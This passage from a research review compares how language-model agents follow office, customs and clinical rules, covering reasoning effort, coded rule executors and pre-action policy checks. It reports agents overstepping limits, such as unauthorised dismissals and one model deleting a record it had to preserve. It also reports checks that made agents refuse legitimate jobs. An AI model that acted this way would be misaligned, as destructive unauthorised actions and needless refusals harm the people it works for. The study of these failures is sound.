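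| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 7.3% | 7.3% | 0.0 | 2.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6.9% | 9.2% | +2.3 | 2.4 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.8% | 1.9% | +1.1 | 1.0 |

None of these changes is significant, including GLM 5.2's loss. Seven models improved and one declined, which suggests a small benefit. The average change is +1.2 points, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.6 to +3.1. Since a default setting can already include a lot of reasoning, the comparison doesn't measure how models perform with very little.

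Panavas and colleagues conclude that more reasoning improves compliance only when the agent has missed an inference, not when it has failed to read something. They did not sort the failures at each effort setting by type, so this remains a hypothesis. Their examples do show that high effort does not prevent all failures, since one of GPT-5.5's unauthorised dismissals and Claude Opus 4.8's misattributed approval both happened at the model's highest setting.

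Scores have risen a great deal since July, but not because of effort settings. Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a leaderboard page that also covers HANDBOOK.md, lists Gemini 4 Neon, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 52.3 per cent each. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 47.7 per cent at its maximum setting, 37 points above Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its maximum. The page reports these newer models' scores only at high or maximum settings, so it is unclear how much effort affects them.

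### Counting, coordination and exact form

An average change near zero can hide gains on some rules and losses on others. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) looked for this in models that let users switch reasoning, or "thinking", on and off. It tested them on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as writing a given number of words or using no commas.

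Thinking lowered the share of prompts on which Qwen3 met every requirement by 0.55 to 3.52 percentage points across five model sizes. Between 10 and 20 per cent of prompts switched between pass and fail. With the smallest model, about 45 prompts went from fail to pass and 64 did the reverse, a difference that could be due to chance. Three of four models from another family, Hunyuan, did slightly better with thinking, and the fourth did not change.

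The requirements fell into three groups. Two of these were planning requirements, which involve counting or coordinating parts of the answer, and precision requirements, which depend on exact local form.

| Group | Example | Qwen3 | Qwen3, answers of similar length | Hunyuan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Reach a set number of words | +5.3 | +3.6 | +10.6 to +20.1 |
| Precision | End with an exact phrase | −8.5 | −1.8 | −5.3 to −9.6 |
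| Neutral | Include given keywords | +0.6 | +0.5 | +1.6 to +4.1 |

The figures are changes in percentage points when thinking is on. Senthil Kumar grouped the requirements after seeing the Qwen3 results and put those that thinking consistently harmed under precision, so the split in the Qwen3 columns is partly a product of the grouping. The Hunyuan results are therefore a better test, and all four models show the same split. Answer length explains much of the precision loss, because thinking sometimes led to longer answers with more chances for a stray comma. Among pairs of answers whose lengths were within 20 per cent of each other, the loss shrank to 1.8 points.

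Senthil Kumar also used activation patching, which copies part of a model's internal state from one run into another. It works like this for a requirement that the model met in one mode and missed in the other:

1. Run the model in the successful mode and save the outputs of its internal components while it reads the prompt.
2. Run it in the failing mode, but replace one component's output in one layer with the saved version during the reading stage.
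3. Let the model write a new answer, and check whether it now meets the requirement.

At least one such patch repaired 52 per cent of 156 precision failures and 31 per cent of 59 planning failures. This suggests that some precision losses begin before the model writes any reasoning, because switching thinking on changes how it processes the prompt. The gains in planning seem to depend more on the reasoning text itself, which a patch applied while the model reads the prompt cannot supply.

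The patching evidence is only suggestive. The two groups were patched in opposite directions, using the state from the thinking run for planning and from the direct run for precision. When a failure was repairable, more than three quarters of the patches tried on it worked. This rules out a single lucky patch, but the answers may have been so borderline that almost any disturbance would have changed them.

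Models did not always meet the requirements they wrote about in their reasoning. Senthil Kumar had a separate model score how closely the reasoning text matched each requirement. For planning, this score had almost no correlation with success (r ≈ 0.02), and it was highest on average in the 39 cases where thinking had turned a success into a failure.

These models are small and the requirements are artificial, but office procedures contain both kinds of requirement. Scheduling interviews around several people's constraints resembles the planning requirements, and using the exact subject line an insurer demands resembles the precision requirements.

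### Evidence that effort can help a great deal

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the customs researchers) reports the clearest recent gain. Models read a conversation between a user and a chatbot, along with a written policy, and list every rule that the conversation violates. Each of the 1,000 conversations comes with three policies of increasing difficulty. The score averages results under four pass marks, the strictest of which requires an exact match, while the loosest allows a few wrong or missing rules.

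| Policy | Average number of rules | GPT-5.5 at highest effort | Change from low effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent rules | 16.1 | 70.7 | Small |
| With exceptions and conditions | 28.7 | 56.8 | +5.5 |
| The same structure in invented terms | 33.0 | 32.9 | +14.5 |

The two larger gains are unlikely to be due to chance, since each level has about 1,000 cases. Two differences between the tests could explain why the same model gained nothing on HANDBOOK.md. In SafePyramid, the prompt contains the conversation and the whole policy, so the model only has to work out how the policy applies to the conversation. In HANDBOOK.md, the agent also has to find the facts. The SafePyramid comparison also starts from low effort instead of the default, which leaves more room for improvement.

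Language models wrote the policies and voted on the correct answers, and human experts checked samples. High effort might therefore bring GPT-5.5 closer to the other models' judgments without improving its accuracy as much. Even at the highest effort, it listed exactly the right violations in only 35.3 per cent of cases with exceptions and 12.9 per cent of those with invented terms. A common error was to apply an exception because one phrase seemed to match, even though the rest of the conversation ruled it out.

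At the other extreme, some rules are so easy that reasoning effort makes no difference. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Low Reasoning Effort Is Enough for Routine Office Work by Language-Model Agents*, tested two versions of GPT-5.6 on 14 short office jobs, such as coding invoices, with the rules in the prompt. Each job had a queue of items, one of which could be completed only with a forbidden tool. Across 840 runs, the agents followed every rule and never used that tool, at either low or maximum effort. Low effort used about 43 per cent fewer output tokens than maximum effort. This result supports low effort for jobs of this kind but not for harder ones, because perfect scores left no room for more effort to help. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two versions tested, passed under a quarter of its attempts with the long handbooks.

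Older results are less favourable to reasoning. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) found that more reasoning effort reduced accuracy in most comparisons on nine tests, one of which covered airline customer service. The models compared at different effort levels, such as Claude Opus 4.1 and o4-mini, are now well behind the best.

More reasoning effort also did little for agents that should have left a task undone. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026), GPT-5.4 mini received reports of bugs that did not exist. It correctly made no change in 61.5 per cent of cases at low effort and 65.8 per cent at extra-high effort, with a margin of error of about seven points. Changing the prompt helped more. An agent that assumes it should carry out every request may use the extra reasoning only to work out how. That would also be consistent with the unauthorised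 dismissals.

### Missed inferences, missed facts and second thoughts

Together, these experiments support Panavas and colleagues' distinction, although none tests it directly. Deliberation should help an agent that has found a refusal, an exception and the relevant facts but has not noticed that the exception overrides the refusal. The poker experiment is consistent with this. DeepSeek-Reasoner contradicted its own stated rule much less often than Claude Haiku 4.5 did, but wrong estimates remained its largest source of error.

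If a fact is missing, reasoning helps only if it leads the agent to look the fact up. The pharmacy agent needed to open a laboratory file, and WebSailor needed the current tariff. Higher effort can lead agents to do more of this work. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 28.4 model calls at extra-high effort and 14.7 at low effort on programming tasks that it solved at every setting, so the extra calls were unnecessary.

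More checking also fails to help when the agent checks the wrong thing. On one programming test, all eight models that Sun and colleagues tested ran more checks at higher effort, whether they passed a task at both effort settings or failed it at both. On a task from another test, GLM 5.2 passed at lower effort. At maximum effort it checked its work more often but failed, because it rewrote a project's history and deleted a record that it had to preserve.

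Each new round of reasoning also gives an agent a chance to abandon a correct conclusion it has already reached. The finance agent did this when it dropped its correct suspicion about who had posted the approval. Yang and colleagues also report "unnecessary self-correction" in customs work, but their main example is weaker evidence. Gemini Deep Research classified a forklift safety cage as a steel article after arguing that it was an accessory and not a part. The published summary shows an overcomplicated argument, but it doesn't show Gemini giving a correct answer and then withdrawing it.

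It is hard to tell how often higher effort makes an agent fail a task it would have completed at lower effort. On 89 terminal tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol failed eight at extra-high effort that it had completed at high effort, and completed five that it had failed. But each task ran only once per setting, and when Sun and colleagues repeated runs on another test, such reversals happened about as often as expected by chance.

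They suggest starting at the lowest effort and raising it only after a check finds a failure. For every model and test they tried, this succeeded at least as often as constant maximum effort. It requires a reliable check and a task the agent can safely attempt again. For example, a program can test code before anyone uses it, but a second attempt cannot undo a dismissal the agent has already announced to the company.

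## Should the model or ordinary code carry out the rules?

An organisation can have ordinary code apply the rules and the model supply the facts, whereas raising reasoning effort still leaves the model to apply the rules. In one comparison on lung cancer cases, code chose the same branch of the guideline as the patient's doctor about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for a small model given the same facts and the rules in its prompt. Other tests show smaller gains, and in one of them coded rules made a good agent considerably worse.

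### MedDEx: the model reads, the code decides

MedDEx plans treatment from clinical guidelines. Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, represent each guideline as a triple (P, F, G). P is the list of conditions that matter, F holds formulas for anything that has to be calculated, and G is a decision graph whose branches test the conditions. A case goes through three stages:

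1. The model reads the patient's record and gives each condition in P a value from a fixed list. It also extracts the raw evidence that F needs, such as the size of a tumour.
2. The rule executor applies F to the evidence, then follows G from its entry point, testing conditions at each branch until it reaches an end point. This stage makes no model calls.
3. The model writes the treatment plan using the record, the facts and the guideline text for that end point only.

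For lung cancer, the executor sorts patients into nine treatment scenarios. It tries the tests below in order and stops at the first that fits. "Metastatic" means the cancer has spread to distant parts of the body. A driver mutation is one that helps the cancer grow and that certain drugs can target. N is the standard grade for lymph node involvement, and T is the standard grade for the tumour itself.

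| Order | Test | Scenario |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Metastatic, driver mutation, worse after earlier treatment | Later treatment, with driver |
| 2 | Metastatic, driver mutation | First treatment, with driver |
| 3 | Metastatic, at most five lesions, no earlier treatment | Limited spread |
| 4 | Metastatic, worse after earlier treatment | Later treatment, no driver |
| 5 | Any other metastatic case | First treatment, no driver |
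| 6 | Not metastatic, curative surgery done | Treatment after surgery |
| 7 | Not metastatic, node grade N3 | Locally advanced, inoperable |
| 8 | Not metastatic, N2, T3 or T4 | Possibly operable |
| 9 | Any other case | Operable |

A surgeon had removed a 1.8 cm lung tumour from one patient. One of two lymph nodes at the root of the lung contained cancer, and the tumour had a driver mutation in the EGFR gene. The model extracted these facts, and the code converted them to a stage: T1b for the size, N1 for the node and M0 for no distant spread. The case did not match tests 1 to 5 because the cancer was not metastatic. It matched test 6, so the model received the guideline text on treatment after surgery. The model recommended at least three years of osimertinib, a drug that targets EGFR mutations, which was also the treating doctor's choice.

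The order of the tests matters here. If the code had checked nodes and tumour size before checking whether the patient had had surgery, this patient would have reached scenario 9, and the model would have received advice about an operation that had already happened. The model, rather than the executor, chose the drug. Test 6 does not check for the mutation, so the model had to connect it with osimertinib when it wrote the plan.

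### The same facts with and without code

Lu and colleagues tested the executor against a model on LungCURE, a set of 1,000 lung cancer cases that includes the plan each patient's doctor wrote. Both received the same extracted facts and the correct stage, and only had to choose one of the nine scenarios. A keyword program derived the reference scenario from the doctor's plan. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each method matched that reference. Each middle row adds something to the prompt or procedure in the row above it, except that the last middle row drops the written reasoning.

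| Scenario chosen by | All cases | Not metastatic | Metastatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, with a list of the scenarios | 38.3 | 69.4 | 4.9 |
| + the guideline's entry rules, word for word | 59.5 | 69.2 | 49.1 |
| + step-by-step reasoning | 58.3 | 64.2 | 52.1 |
| + nine worked examples | 35.4 | 58.2 | 11.0 |
| + a vote over five answers | 36.1 | 58.2 | 12.5 |
| + output restricted to valid answers, no reasoning | 12.0 | 23.3 | 0.0 |
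| Rule executor | 79.9 | 73.5 | 86.8 |

Adding the rules to the prompt raised agreement by 21 points, a much clearer effect than the three-point loss in the customs experiment. All of the gain came from metastatic cases, where the model had chosen the right scenario only 4.9 per cent of the time without the rules. That is worse than guessing among five scenarios, so the model must have been making the same mistake repeatedly. The entry rules probably supplied the guideline's way of dividing these cases, which was not clear from the scenario names. This fits the pattern in the skills experiments, where guidance helped most when it supplied a convention the agent lacked.

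The executor's remaining lead of 20 points also came almost entirely from metastatic cases. In the other cases, it led the model with the rules by only four points. Lu and colleagues scored the choices by broader groups of scenarios too, and by that measure the model with step-by-step reasoning matched the executor at 94.2 per cent. So when the model picked the wrong scenario, it had usually still found the right part of the guideline.

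Retrieved guideline text had the opposite effect to the entry rules. On two other medical tests, MedGUIDE and MEGA-CDP, a version of the system that searched the guidelines for relevant passages scored lower than a single model call on five of six measures. The largest drop was from 68.8 to 51.7 per cent, for Qwen3-8B on MedGUIDE. Passages that resemble the patient's record are not necessarily the ones needed to decide the case. It is unclear how much guideline text was in the single model call's prompt. Lu and colleagues gave every method the same guideline knowledge, so the losses may come from replacing a complete guideline with excerpts rather than from adding a rule.

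### How much of the gain reaches the treatment plan

Choosing the right scenario is only an intermediate step. When Lu and colleagues let the model, instead of the executor, choose the scenario, agreement between the final plan and the doctor's plan fell by only 4.7 points, from 65.5 to 60.8. The model seems to have chosen from the bare list of scenarios, and with that list it matched the reference 41.6 points less often than the executor did. Neighbouring scenarios must often lead to similar plans, or the model must partly recover from wrong choices when it writes the plan from the full record.

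Giving the model the text for all nine scenarios lowered agreement much more, by 15.7 points. So a model given the text for one scenario, often the wrong one, wrote better plans than a model given all nine. Much of MedDEx's advantage may come from shortening what the model has to read, which code can do even when it picks the wrong scenario.

Results on the other two tests depend on what the answer key measures. On MEGA-CDP, MedDEx with Qwen3-8B reached the expected conclusion in 96.3 per cent of cases, compared with 83.7 per cent for the best system that left the decision to the model. But the test's answers follow the same published decision trees that Lu and colleagues turned into code. The code will rarely be wrong if it is given the right facts, so the score mainly measures how well the model reads the record.

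On MedGUIDE, MedDEx led the best rival by under half a point for both models tested, which is less than the standard error of about 0.7 points for two independent samples of 7,747 questions. The executor can leave several answer options, and the model then has to choose among them. The benefit on this test was fewer model calls. MedDEx used two per case, while the closest rival for Qwen3-8B, a system in which several simulated specialists confer, used about 21.

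The comparison's biggest limitation is that the models tested have only 7 to 8 billion parameters. Lu and colleagues used much stronger models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, to draft the executor's code, but did not test how well those two apply the guidelines themselves. A leading model might close most of the gap with code on nine short rules. The comparison is therefore good evidence for using code with small, cheap models, but weak evidence about the strongest ones.

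### When code controls the order of work

Code can also fix the sequence of steps and leave each judgment to the model. The customs system of Zhang and colleagues works this way:

1. The model turns the product description into a fixed set of attributes, including material, form and function.
2. Code searches the tariff by keywords and by similarity of meaning, and merges the two rankings into about forty headings.
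3. The model compares these using only the wording of the headings, and keeps about ten.
4. Code loads the legal notes that apply to those ten. The model ranks them again, may reject one because of a single exclusion, and keeps three.
5. The model chooses a subheading under Rule 6.
6. The model scores the three best codes, listing points for and against each and quoting the notes that support it.

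The model still applies the General Rules in this system, so the system isn't a rule executor. The code determines which rules and notes the model sees at each step and stops it from skipping ahead. Most of the system's disagreements with the answer key over headings arise in step 4.

Using Qwen3.6-plus, the workflow matched HSCodeComp's answer key on 75.0 per cent of four-digit headings and 64.2 per cent of six-digit codes. SmolAgent with GPT-5, the best of the agents that planned their own steps in the study by Yang and colleagues, scored 72.1 and 62.4 per cent. The four-digit difference is only slightly larger than one standard error and the six-digit difference is smaller than one, so both could easily be due to chance, even if the disputed answer key is correct.

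The two systems differ in more than their planning. SmolAgent could see product images, while the workflow used text. Qwen3.6-plus ran without its reasoning mode and may be weaker than GPT-5 on this task, which would favour the workflow. But Zhang and colleagues revised their system through several releases before publishing these scores and don't mention a separate set of products for development, so they may have tuned it to the test. A fair comparison would run both designs with the same underlying model on products that neither team had seen.

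The workflow is easier to defend as an aid to a human classifier. The answer key's heading was among its top three suggestions in 91.5 per cent of cases, and each suggestion comes with a quotation that a customs officer can check. Zhang and colleagues also argue that the design does not depend on a top model, because a much smaller one gave the same six-digit code as the larger one for 77.4 per cent of products. But that level of agreement shows only that the smaller model's own accuracy is somewhere between 42 and 87 per cent.

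Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *STAGE*, make the controlled comparison that is missing in customs. Their team at the bank BMO turned five office procedures into graphs of small tasks. The model makes one judgment in each task, and code uses the result to select the next task. They compared this with a version that used the same graph, facts and model but let the model select the next task. The table shows the percentage of cases that succeeded in all three attempts.

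| Procedure | Model | Code selects next task | Model selects next task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecoms support | GPT-5.6 Luna | 92.5 | 45.0 |
| Telecoms support | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.5 | 20.0 |
| Payment disputes | GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.0 | 84.0 |
| Payment disputes | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.0 | 34.0 |

These effects are large, and GPT-5.6 Luna is a fairly recent model, though a cheap one. But the test was harder than necessary because the model could jump to any task in the graph, including ones the procedure never allows next. It would probably have done better if it had been limited to the permitted next tasks. Outsiders also can't inspect the payment disputes, which are the bank's own cases.

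Success fell by 22.5 to 74 points when the model saw the complete policy at every task, even though code was still in control. As with the nine lung cancer scenarios, giving the model only the relevant text was at least as important as having code make the choices. *Beyond IVR* (2026) reports a similar result. In 703 simulated support conversations, GPT-4o mini with a prompt that changed as the procedure advanced followed policy better than the stronger GPT-4o with one fixed prompt.

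### Code that limits the choices

With a customs tree, code can also control the model less strictly, by removing impossible options and letting the model choose among the rest. In *Constraint-Aware Hierarchical Search for Regulation-Driven Fine-Grained Classification* (Wang, Tan and Chen, 2026), a language model first converts the regulations into a searchable tree, with notes, exclusions and definitions attached to the branches they govern. At each branch, code shortlists up to eight of the next branches down, and the model picks one or stops.

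For a plug-in hybrid car with a 2.5-litre petrol engine, a search for similar wording may find 8703.23, which covers cars with only a petrol engine, or 8703.40, which covers hybrids that can't be charged from a socket. The right code is 8703.60, which covers hybrids that can. Comparing the three side by side makes it easier to see that the choice depends on whether the car can be charged from a socket.

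Wang and colleagues built four test sets and ran every method three times with DeepSeek V3.2.

| Test set | Cases | Constrained search | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult customs cases | 370 | 58.3% | 47.9% |
| Simple customs cases | 370 | 90.4% | 80.5% |
| Export control list | 270 | 78.6% | 78.0% |
| School equipment | 300 | 96.1% | 85.6% |

The gain is about ten points on three sets and negligible on the export control list, where an ordinary search already found the relevant entries. These results are not comparable with those on HSCodeComp, because the products differ and the descriptions are complete. The team removed or revised any case that lacked a decisive fact, whereas real marketplace listings often lack one.

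The constraint may not explain most of the gain. The reported version first searches the whole tree for a promising branch, then works down from there. When Wang and colleagues made it start at the root and descend one level at a time, its score on difficult customs cases dropped to 50.5 per cent, only 2.6 points above the best alternative. A strict descent gives the model more chances to choose a wrong branch, and it can't go back. A program can sometimes search a hierarchy better by not following it level by level, as long as the final answer still satisfies the rules along its path.

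Giving the model each branch's notes, exclusions and definitions as well as its title and main text also raised accuracy, by 2.3 points on difficult customs cases and 9.5 on simple ones. The added material included short extracts from the source, so the notes may not account for the whole gain. Still, the result gives some support to the conjecture that missing notes hurt models' performance in customs more than a shortage of general principles does.

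### Checking an action before it happens

An organisation may prefer to let the agent work freely and block only forbidden actions. In the airline tasks of τ²-bench, the booking tools accept any properly formatted request, even one that violates the airline's policy. If the agent cancels a ticket against policy, the tool reports success and the record shows no sign of a mistake.

In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) added four short programs that check such requests first. One looks up the fare, booking time, insurance and flights already taken, then blocks a cancellation if the policy doesn't allow it. The agent receives the reason and can try something else. With these checks, GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 29.6 to 42.0 per cent over 250 attempts, and a repeat with 750 attempts found almost the same gain. The share of tasks it completed in all five attempts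 rose from 8 to 26 per cent. A newer model, GPT-5.2, went from 61.2 to 71.6 per cent, although the 95 per cent interval for that gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points.

Some checks were much more accurate than others. Reddy and colleagues compared each refusal with the expected solution. The cancellation check was right all 161 times it refused a request, but the baggage check was right only 2 times out of 42. With a fifth check added, removing the cancellation check lowered the success rate by 2 points, while removing any one of the other four raised it by 3 to 6 points. These changes may be ordinary variation, but they are no evidence that the other four checks helped.

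A check is also pointless where the tool already enforces the rule. In τ²-bench's shop tasks, the tools reject forbidden requests themselves. Adding checks there lowered the score from 62.5 to 57.8 per cent, partly because a coding mistake blocked corrected requests.

Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows*, had language models write such checks from the policy document. They tested the checks on 22 airline tasks in which the customer asks for something the policy forbids. The success rate rose from 45.0 to 68.5 per cent, and the average chance of succeeding in all ten attempts at a task rose from 22.7 to 50.0 per cent. Showing the agent the policy again before each action raised that chance to only 27.3 per cent. This suggests the benefit came more from blocking the action, or from the refusal message, than from an extra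 reminder of the rule.

Testing an agent only on forbidden requests doesn't show how often it refuses allowed ones. In *PolicyGuard*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) ran checks generated by Zwerdling and colleagues' method on all 50 airline tasks, 24 of which call for a refusal and 26 for an action. They counted a task as passed only if the agent succeeded in all four attempts.

| Agent | Refusals right, without and with checks | Actions right, without and with checks |
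|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 18 → 21 | 5 → 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23 → 24 | 13 → 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18 → 19 | 6 → 3 |

With the code check, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made one more correct refusal but completed eight fewer legitimate jobs, so its overall score fell by 14 points. When an agent already refuses well, a check can add few correct refusals, but an inaccurate one can still block many legitimate jobs. Adding code may therefore become less worthwhile as models improve, unless the checks are very accurate.

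Kang and colleagues used this result to argue for their own alternative, in which a second language model reads the whole conversation and approves or blocks each action. It raised all three agents' overall scores by 6 to 12 points. The comparison with code may not be entirely fair, because Kang and colleagues report that the checks they ran could not consult the conversation, whereas Zwerdling and colleagues describe checks that can. The losses may therefore reflect one version of the software more than a general weakness of code.

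### Do the objections to code hold up?

Vague terms are the clearest obstacle to carrying out rules in ordinary code. No program can decide whether a component gives a product its essential character, and Reddy and colleagues limit their method to rules that code can check against stored data. Kang and colleagues estimate that about two thirds of the airline's requirements depend on what happened in the conversation, such as whether the customer confirmed the booking after seeing a summary. When they withheld the dialogue from their checking model, it approved no changes in the tasks that required them.

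But some of these conditions stop being vague once they are recorded as facts. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026; a different team from RuleWeaver's) presents a checker that accepts a confirmation only from the customer's messages, not from the agent's claims, and cancels it after one use. In the airline tasks, the share of changes that broke the encoded policy fell from 66.3 to 2.6 per cent. MedDEx has the model judge whether a clinical condition holds, and code then works out what follows. So even where the objection rules out coding the judgment, code can still carry out the steps after it.

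Wrong facts are a more serious problem, because an executor gives a definite answer even when its inputs are wrong. In the full version of MedDEx, where the model also supplies the evidence for the stage, Qwen2.5-7B got the exact stage right in only 26.9 per cent of the English cases. The executor then matched the doctor's scenario in 67.0 per cent of cases, compared with 79.9 per cent in the test that supplied the correct stage. When Lu and colleagues replaced the structured facts with a free-text summary and let the model predict the stage, the match fell to 24.7 per cent, which is lower than the model scored without an executor when it had good facts.

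Code offers some protection when the facts are in a database. In one airline task, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation. Agents with the cancellation check succeeded in all 16 attempts because the check looked up the booking, while agents without checks succeeded at most once in 16. A model that extracts facts from a messy listing or a doctor's letter has no such record to check them against.

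Mistakes in translating rules into code are common. Yu and colleagues had a language model convert an airline's policy and a shop's policy five times each, then looked for rules that could not work as written. They found structural defects in 29 of 79 candidate rules for the airline and 7 of 53 for the shop. One shop rule required agents to identify the customer before using any tool, which blocked the tools that identify customers. A stronger model made fewer such mistakes but still produced an airline rule that would have blocked every request.

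Simple programs caught these defects by comparing each rule with the list of available tools. They can't detect a rule that runs but misstates the policy. A telecoms policy told agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, and the model turned this into a ban on requesting payment while a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues found the mistake by replaying old conversations. The rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful cases. Replaying conversations works well for code because code makes the same mistake every time, but a model's occasional misreading of a rule is much harder to catch.

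Human-written tests are another safeguard against errors in automatic translation, which were still common in 2025. The best checks that Zwerdling and colleagues generated passed an average of 82 per cent of such tests when people had matched the policy to the tools, and 75 per cent when a model did the matching too. Even a perfect translation can enforce a bad policy. Luo and colleagues warn that an error in a graph affects every case that reaches it.

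Upkeep is harder to judge because Luo and colleagues did not measure the effort of writing, checking and updating their graphs. Coded rules can go out of date, for example when the customs tariff changes. In 2022 the Harmonized System gained heading 85.24, for flat panel display modules. The reviewer working with Zhang and colleagues thinks a phone's screen assembly now belongs there instead of with phone parts. A rule coded in 2021 would keep classifying it as a phone part until someone changed the rule. Written instructions and what a model remembers from training also go out of date, so this problem comes partly from having rules at all.

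Writing the code is probably getting easier. MedDEx covers 440 guideline trees for MEGA-CDP alone, and coding assistants wrote the program that runs them. Unlike an office handbook, though, those guidelines already existed as decision trees. People also still have to define the facts that rules can refer to. In NOMOS, someone has to define 34 such conditions across three fields before a model can translate anything.

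Unforeseen cases are the hardest for code because the program needs some way to handle them. The last lung cancer test matches any patient who matched none of the others. A patient might have a small, early tumour but be too frail for surgery. None of the nine tests checks for frailty, so the executor selects the scenario for operable cancer. The model has information about the patient's condition when it writes the plan, but it has to work within that scenario. The result depends on whether the scenario's guideline text covers alternatives to surgery.

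Missing facts raise the same difficulty, and developers have handled them in different ways. In NOMOS, when a fact is missing, a rule that requires a condition blocks the action, while a rule that forbids an action under a condition allows it. Reddy and colleagues allow the action if the check crashes. The version of MedDEx in the experiments uses default values for some missing facts. Referring such cases to a person would be safer in medicine or customs, but neither Lu and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues tested how well their systems recognise when to do that. Leaving the decision to the model does not guarantee safety either, since agents in the handbook test often went ahead when they should have stopped and asked.

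## How should an expert's procedure be written for a model and given to it?

Code can compare a date with a deadline, but rules that need interpretation, such as how to judge what gives a product its essential character, stay in text. Whoever writes them has to decide how much detail to include, what format to use, how to phrase them and when to show them to the model. Good evidence supports writing down definitions and conventions that the model could not know, and some evidence supports showing a rule only when the agent needs it. The evidence on tables versus prose, and on prohibitions versus positive instructions, is much weaker.

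### How much detail to include

Çelebi and Penczynski (2026), in *Much Ado about Prompting*, gave four models three codebooks that economists had written for human coders. One defines when a chat message in an experiment counts as a promise. The other two sort messages by level of strategic thinking, a technical scale from game theory. Each model received a one-line description of the categories, the codebook's full text, or the full text with its worked examples. The table shows how often GPT 5.4 chose the label that two human coders had agreed on.

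| Codebook | One line | Full text | Full text and examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promises | 73.2% | 74.2% | 88.2% |
| Strategic thinking, voting game | 47.4% | 81.3% | 84.0% |
| Strategic thinking, coordination games | 49.6% | 81.0% | 81.7% |

The full text added more than 30 points for the technical concept but only one for the everyday concept. For promises, the improvement came from the 21 worked examples. The other codebooks had 13 and 5 examples, so it is unclear whether examples work better for familiar concepts or whether 21 examples are more useful than 13 or 5.

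The paper's headline range of 82 to 88 per cent applies only to GPT 5.4. The other three models scored between 68 and 87 per cent with the full text and examples. Çelebi and Penczynski also left out every message the human coders disagreed on, so the scores are weak evidence of how the models handle borderline cases, where a written procedure matters most.

GPT 5.4's accuracy did not change significantly when Çelebi and Penczynski lengthened the codebook by 50 to 275 per cent, whether they added relevant explanation or irrelevant text. Smaller models were more sensitive to the added text, and on the voting game they did best with full definitions but little background. These tests were single classifications, however, and extra text may harm performance more in a long task with many tool calls.

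High reasoning effort did not make up for the missing definitions. When GPT 5.4 had only the one-line description, high effort improved its scores on two codebooks but lowered its score on the voting game by 11.5 points. When it had the full text, high effort made no significant difference on any of the three.

Çelebi and Penczynski suggest a simple check for missing detail, which is to reword the prompt and see whether the answers change. If they do, the definitions are probably not specific enough. Stable answers are less informative, because a model can apply a wrong definition consistently.

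### What experts leave out

Experts often omit conventions because they no longer notice using them. *Trace2Policy* (Zha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recorded two auditors at the logistics company SF Express who decide disputes over liability for damaged parcels. A language model turned the recordings into 62 rules. Five models averaged 69.2 per cent accuracy with these rules and 70.3 per cent without them.

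Repeated analysis of the errors then uncovered three missing conventions:

- The audit software displays the current liability code, which the reviewer may have just changed, and not the original one.
- "C:" at the start of a reviewer's comment means that the reviewer is reassigning liability, which counts as approval.
- If head office takes some action on a complaint, it has not necessarily accepted what the complainant asked for.

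No manual contained these conventions, and a model could not have worked them out from general knowledge. It is less clear how much the improved rules helped. On 993 cases, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 43.8 per cent with a minimal prompt and 69.8 per cent with the improved rules, while approving every case would have scored 74.6 per cent. A coded version scored 79.6 per cent, but it also included 22 days of further engineering.

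Asking experts to decide specific cases can reveal what they would not think to write down. Kovalerchuk and Fegley (2025), in *LLM Enhancement with Domain Expert Mental Model to Reduce LLM Hallucination*, illustrate this with a team deciding whether to spend two months on a grant application. The decision depends on seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the project fits the funding call, so there are 128 possible combinations of answers. Their method assumes that a more favorable answer to one question never weakens the case for applying.

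In the example, the expert rejects a project that is good in every respect except fit. The assumption implies that the expert would also reject the 63 other combinations without fit. This one answer settles half of the 128 combinations and shows that lack of fit is a veto, which a written list of seven considerations could easily hide. Four answers settle 83 combinations.

These answers also show how much compliance matters. The expert rejects a project that has only fit, organisational readiness, technical feasibility and funding, so the expert must also reject one that has only fit, readiness and funding. But the expert accepts that second project if it also has a plan for compliance.

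The method suits approvals and screening better than customs classification, where most facts about a product can't be ranked as better or worse. The example shows how to extract the rules, but not whether a model decides better with them.

### Prose, tables and workflows

Decision Model and Notation is an industry standard for writing decisions as tables, with conditions in the columns and one rule per row. Abedi and Jalali (2025), in *DMN-Guided Prompting*, give a loan table as an example:

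| Salary | Credit score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Over 50,000 | 700 or more | Approve |
| Over 50,000 | 650 to 699 | Manual review |
| Any | Any | Decline |

A table like this makes gaps easy to spot, but it still needs a rule for which row applies when several match. Abedi and Jalali intend the rows to apply from top to bottom, yet their table is labeled "Unique", which in the standard means that no case may match more than one row. An applicant with a salary of 60,000 and a score of 720 matches both the first row and the last.

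Abedi and Jalali used GPT-4o to give students feedback on business process designs under nine rules. They reported 87 per cent accuracy with decision tables and 54 per cent with a prompt for step-by-step reasoning, but the two figures can't come from the same labels. The published labels mark 91 of 126 judgements as positive. A prompt that identified all 91 would be right in at least 72 per cent of its positive verdicts, even if it wrongly accepted the other 35. But they report that the step-by-step prompt identified every positive and was right in only 36 per cent of its positive verdicts. The 33-point gap is therefore not a reliable measure of how much tables help.

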